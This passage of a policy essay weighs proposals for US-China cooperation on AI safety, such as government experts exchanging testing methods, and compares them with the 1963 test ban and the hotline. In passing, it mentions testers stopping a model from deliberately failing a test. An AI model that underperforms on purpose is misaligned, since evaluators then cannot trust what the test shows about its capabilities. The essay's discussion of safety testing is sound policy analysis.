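*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes less than either of these. Experts from the two governments would meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and making them safer. They would start with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. The meetings would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models, or limits on open-source releases.

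Many AI safeguards could work like the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons for wanting humans to control those weapons, so neither needed to verify the other's promise. Similarly, China does not want criminals attacking its power grid with a Chinese AI model, whatever the US does. If American testers explained how they stop a model from deliberately failing a test, Chinese testers could use the method without a formal agreement.

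Technical exchange has two problems. The best tests for hacking or bioweapons may reveal how to do harm, so each government will hold some back. Exchange also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that both countries' experts consider dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, once regular contact has built some trust, but they advise against aiming for even shared norms now. Their advice seems too cautious after the leaders' statement on military AI. Technical exchange is still the easiest of the three to start, and it could make the tests for a later safety floor more comparable.

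### The test ban of 1963

McGuire points to the agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within a year, the US and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline between their capitals and, with Britain, signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The hotline is a good precedent for the US-China incident channel because it required the two countries to answer each other, but not to trust each other's intentions. The test ban prohibited tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive material that other countries could detect. It allowed underground tests because they were harder to identify from abroad and the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could likewise start with published models, which anyone can download and test, and leave unreleased ones for later.

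The comparison fails in other ways. Governments owned every nuclear bomb, whereas private companies build frontier models and compete to sell them. Training a model releases no radioactive fallout to detect, and people can easily copy the finished weights. McGuire adds that the crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into taking responsibility, and that China's leaders have had no comparable experience. Mythos has alarmed them somewhat but has not brought them within days of a war.

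China also refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first nuclear bomb the following year. A safety floor without China would similarly fail to constrain Chinese AI development.
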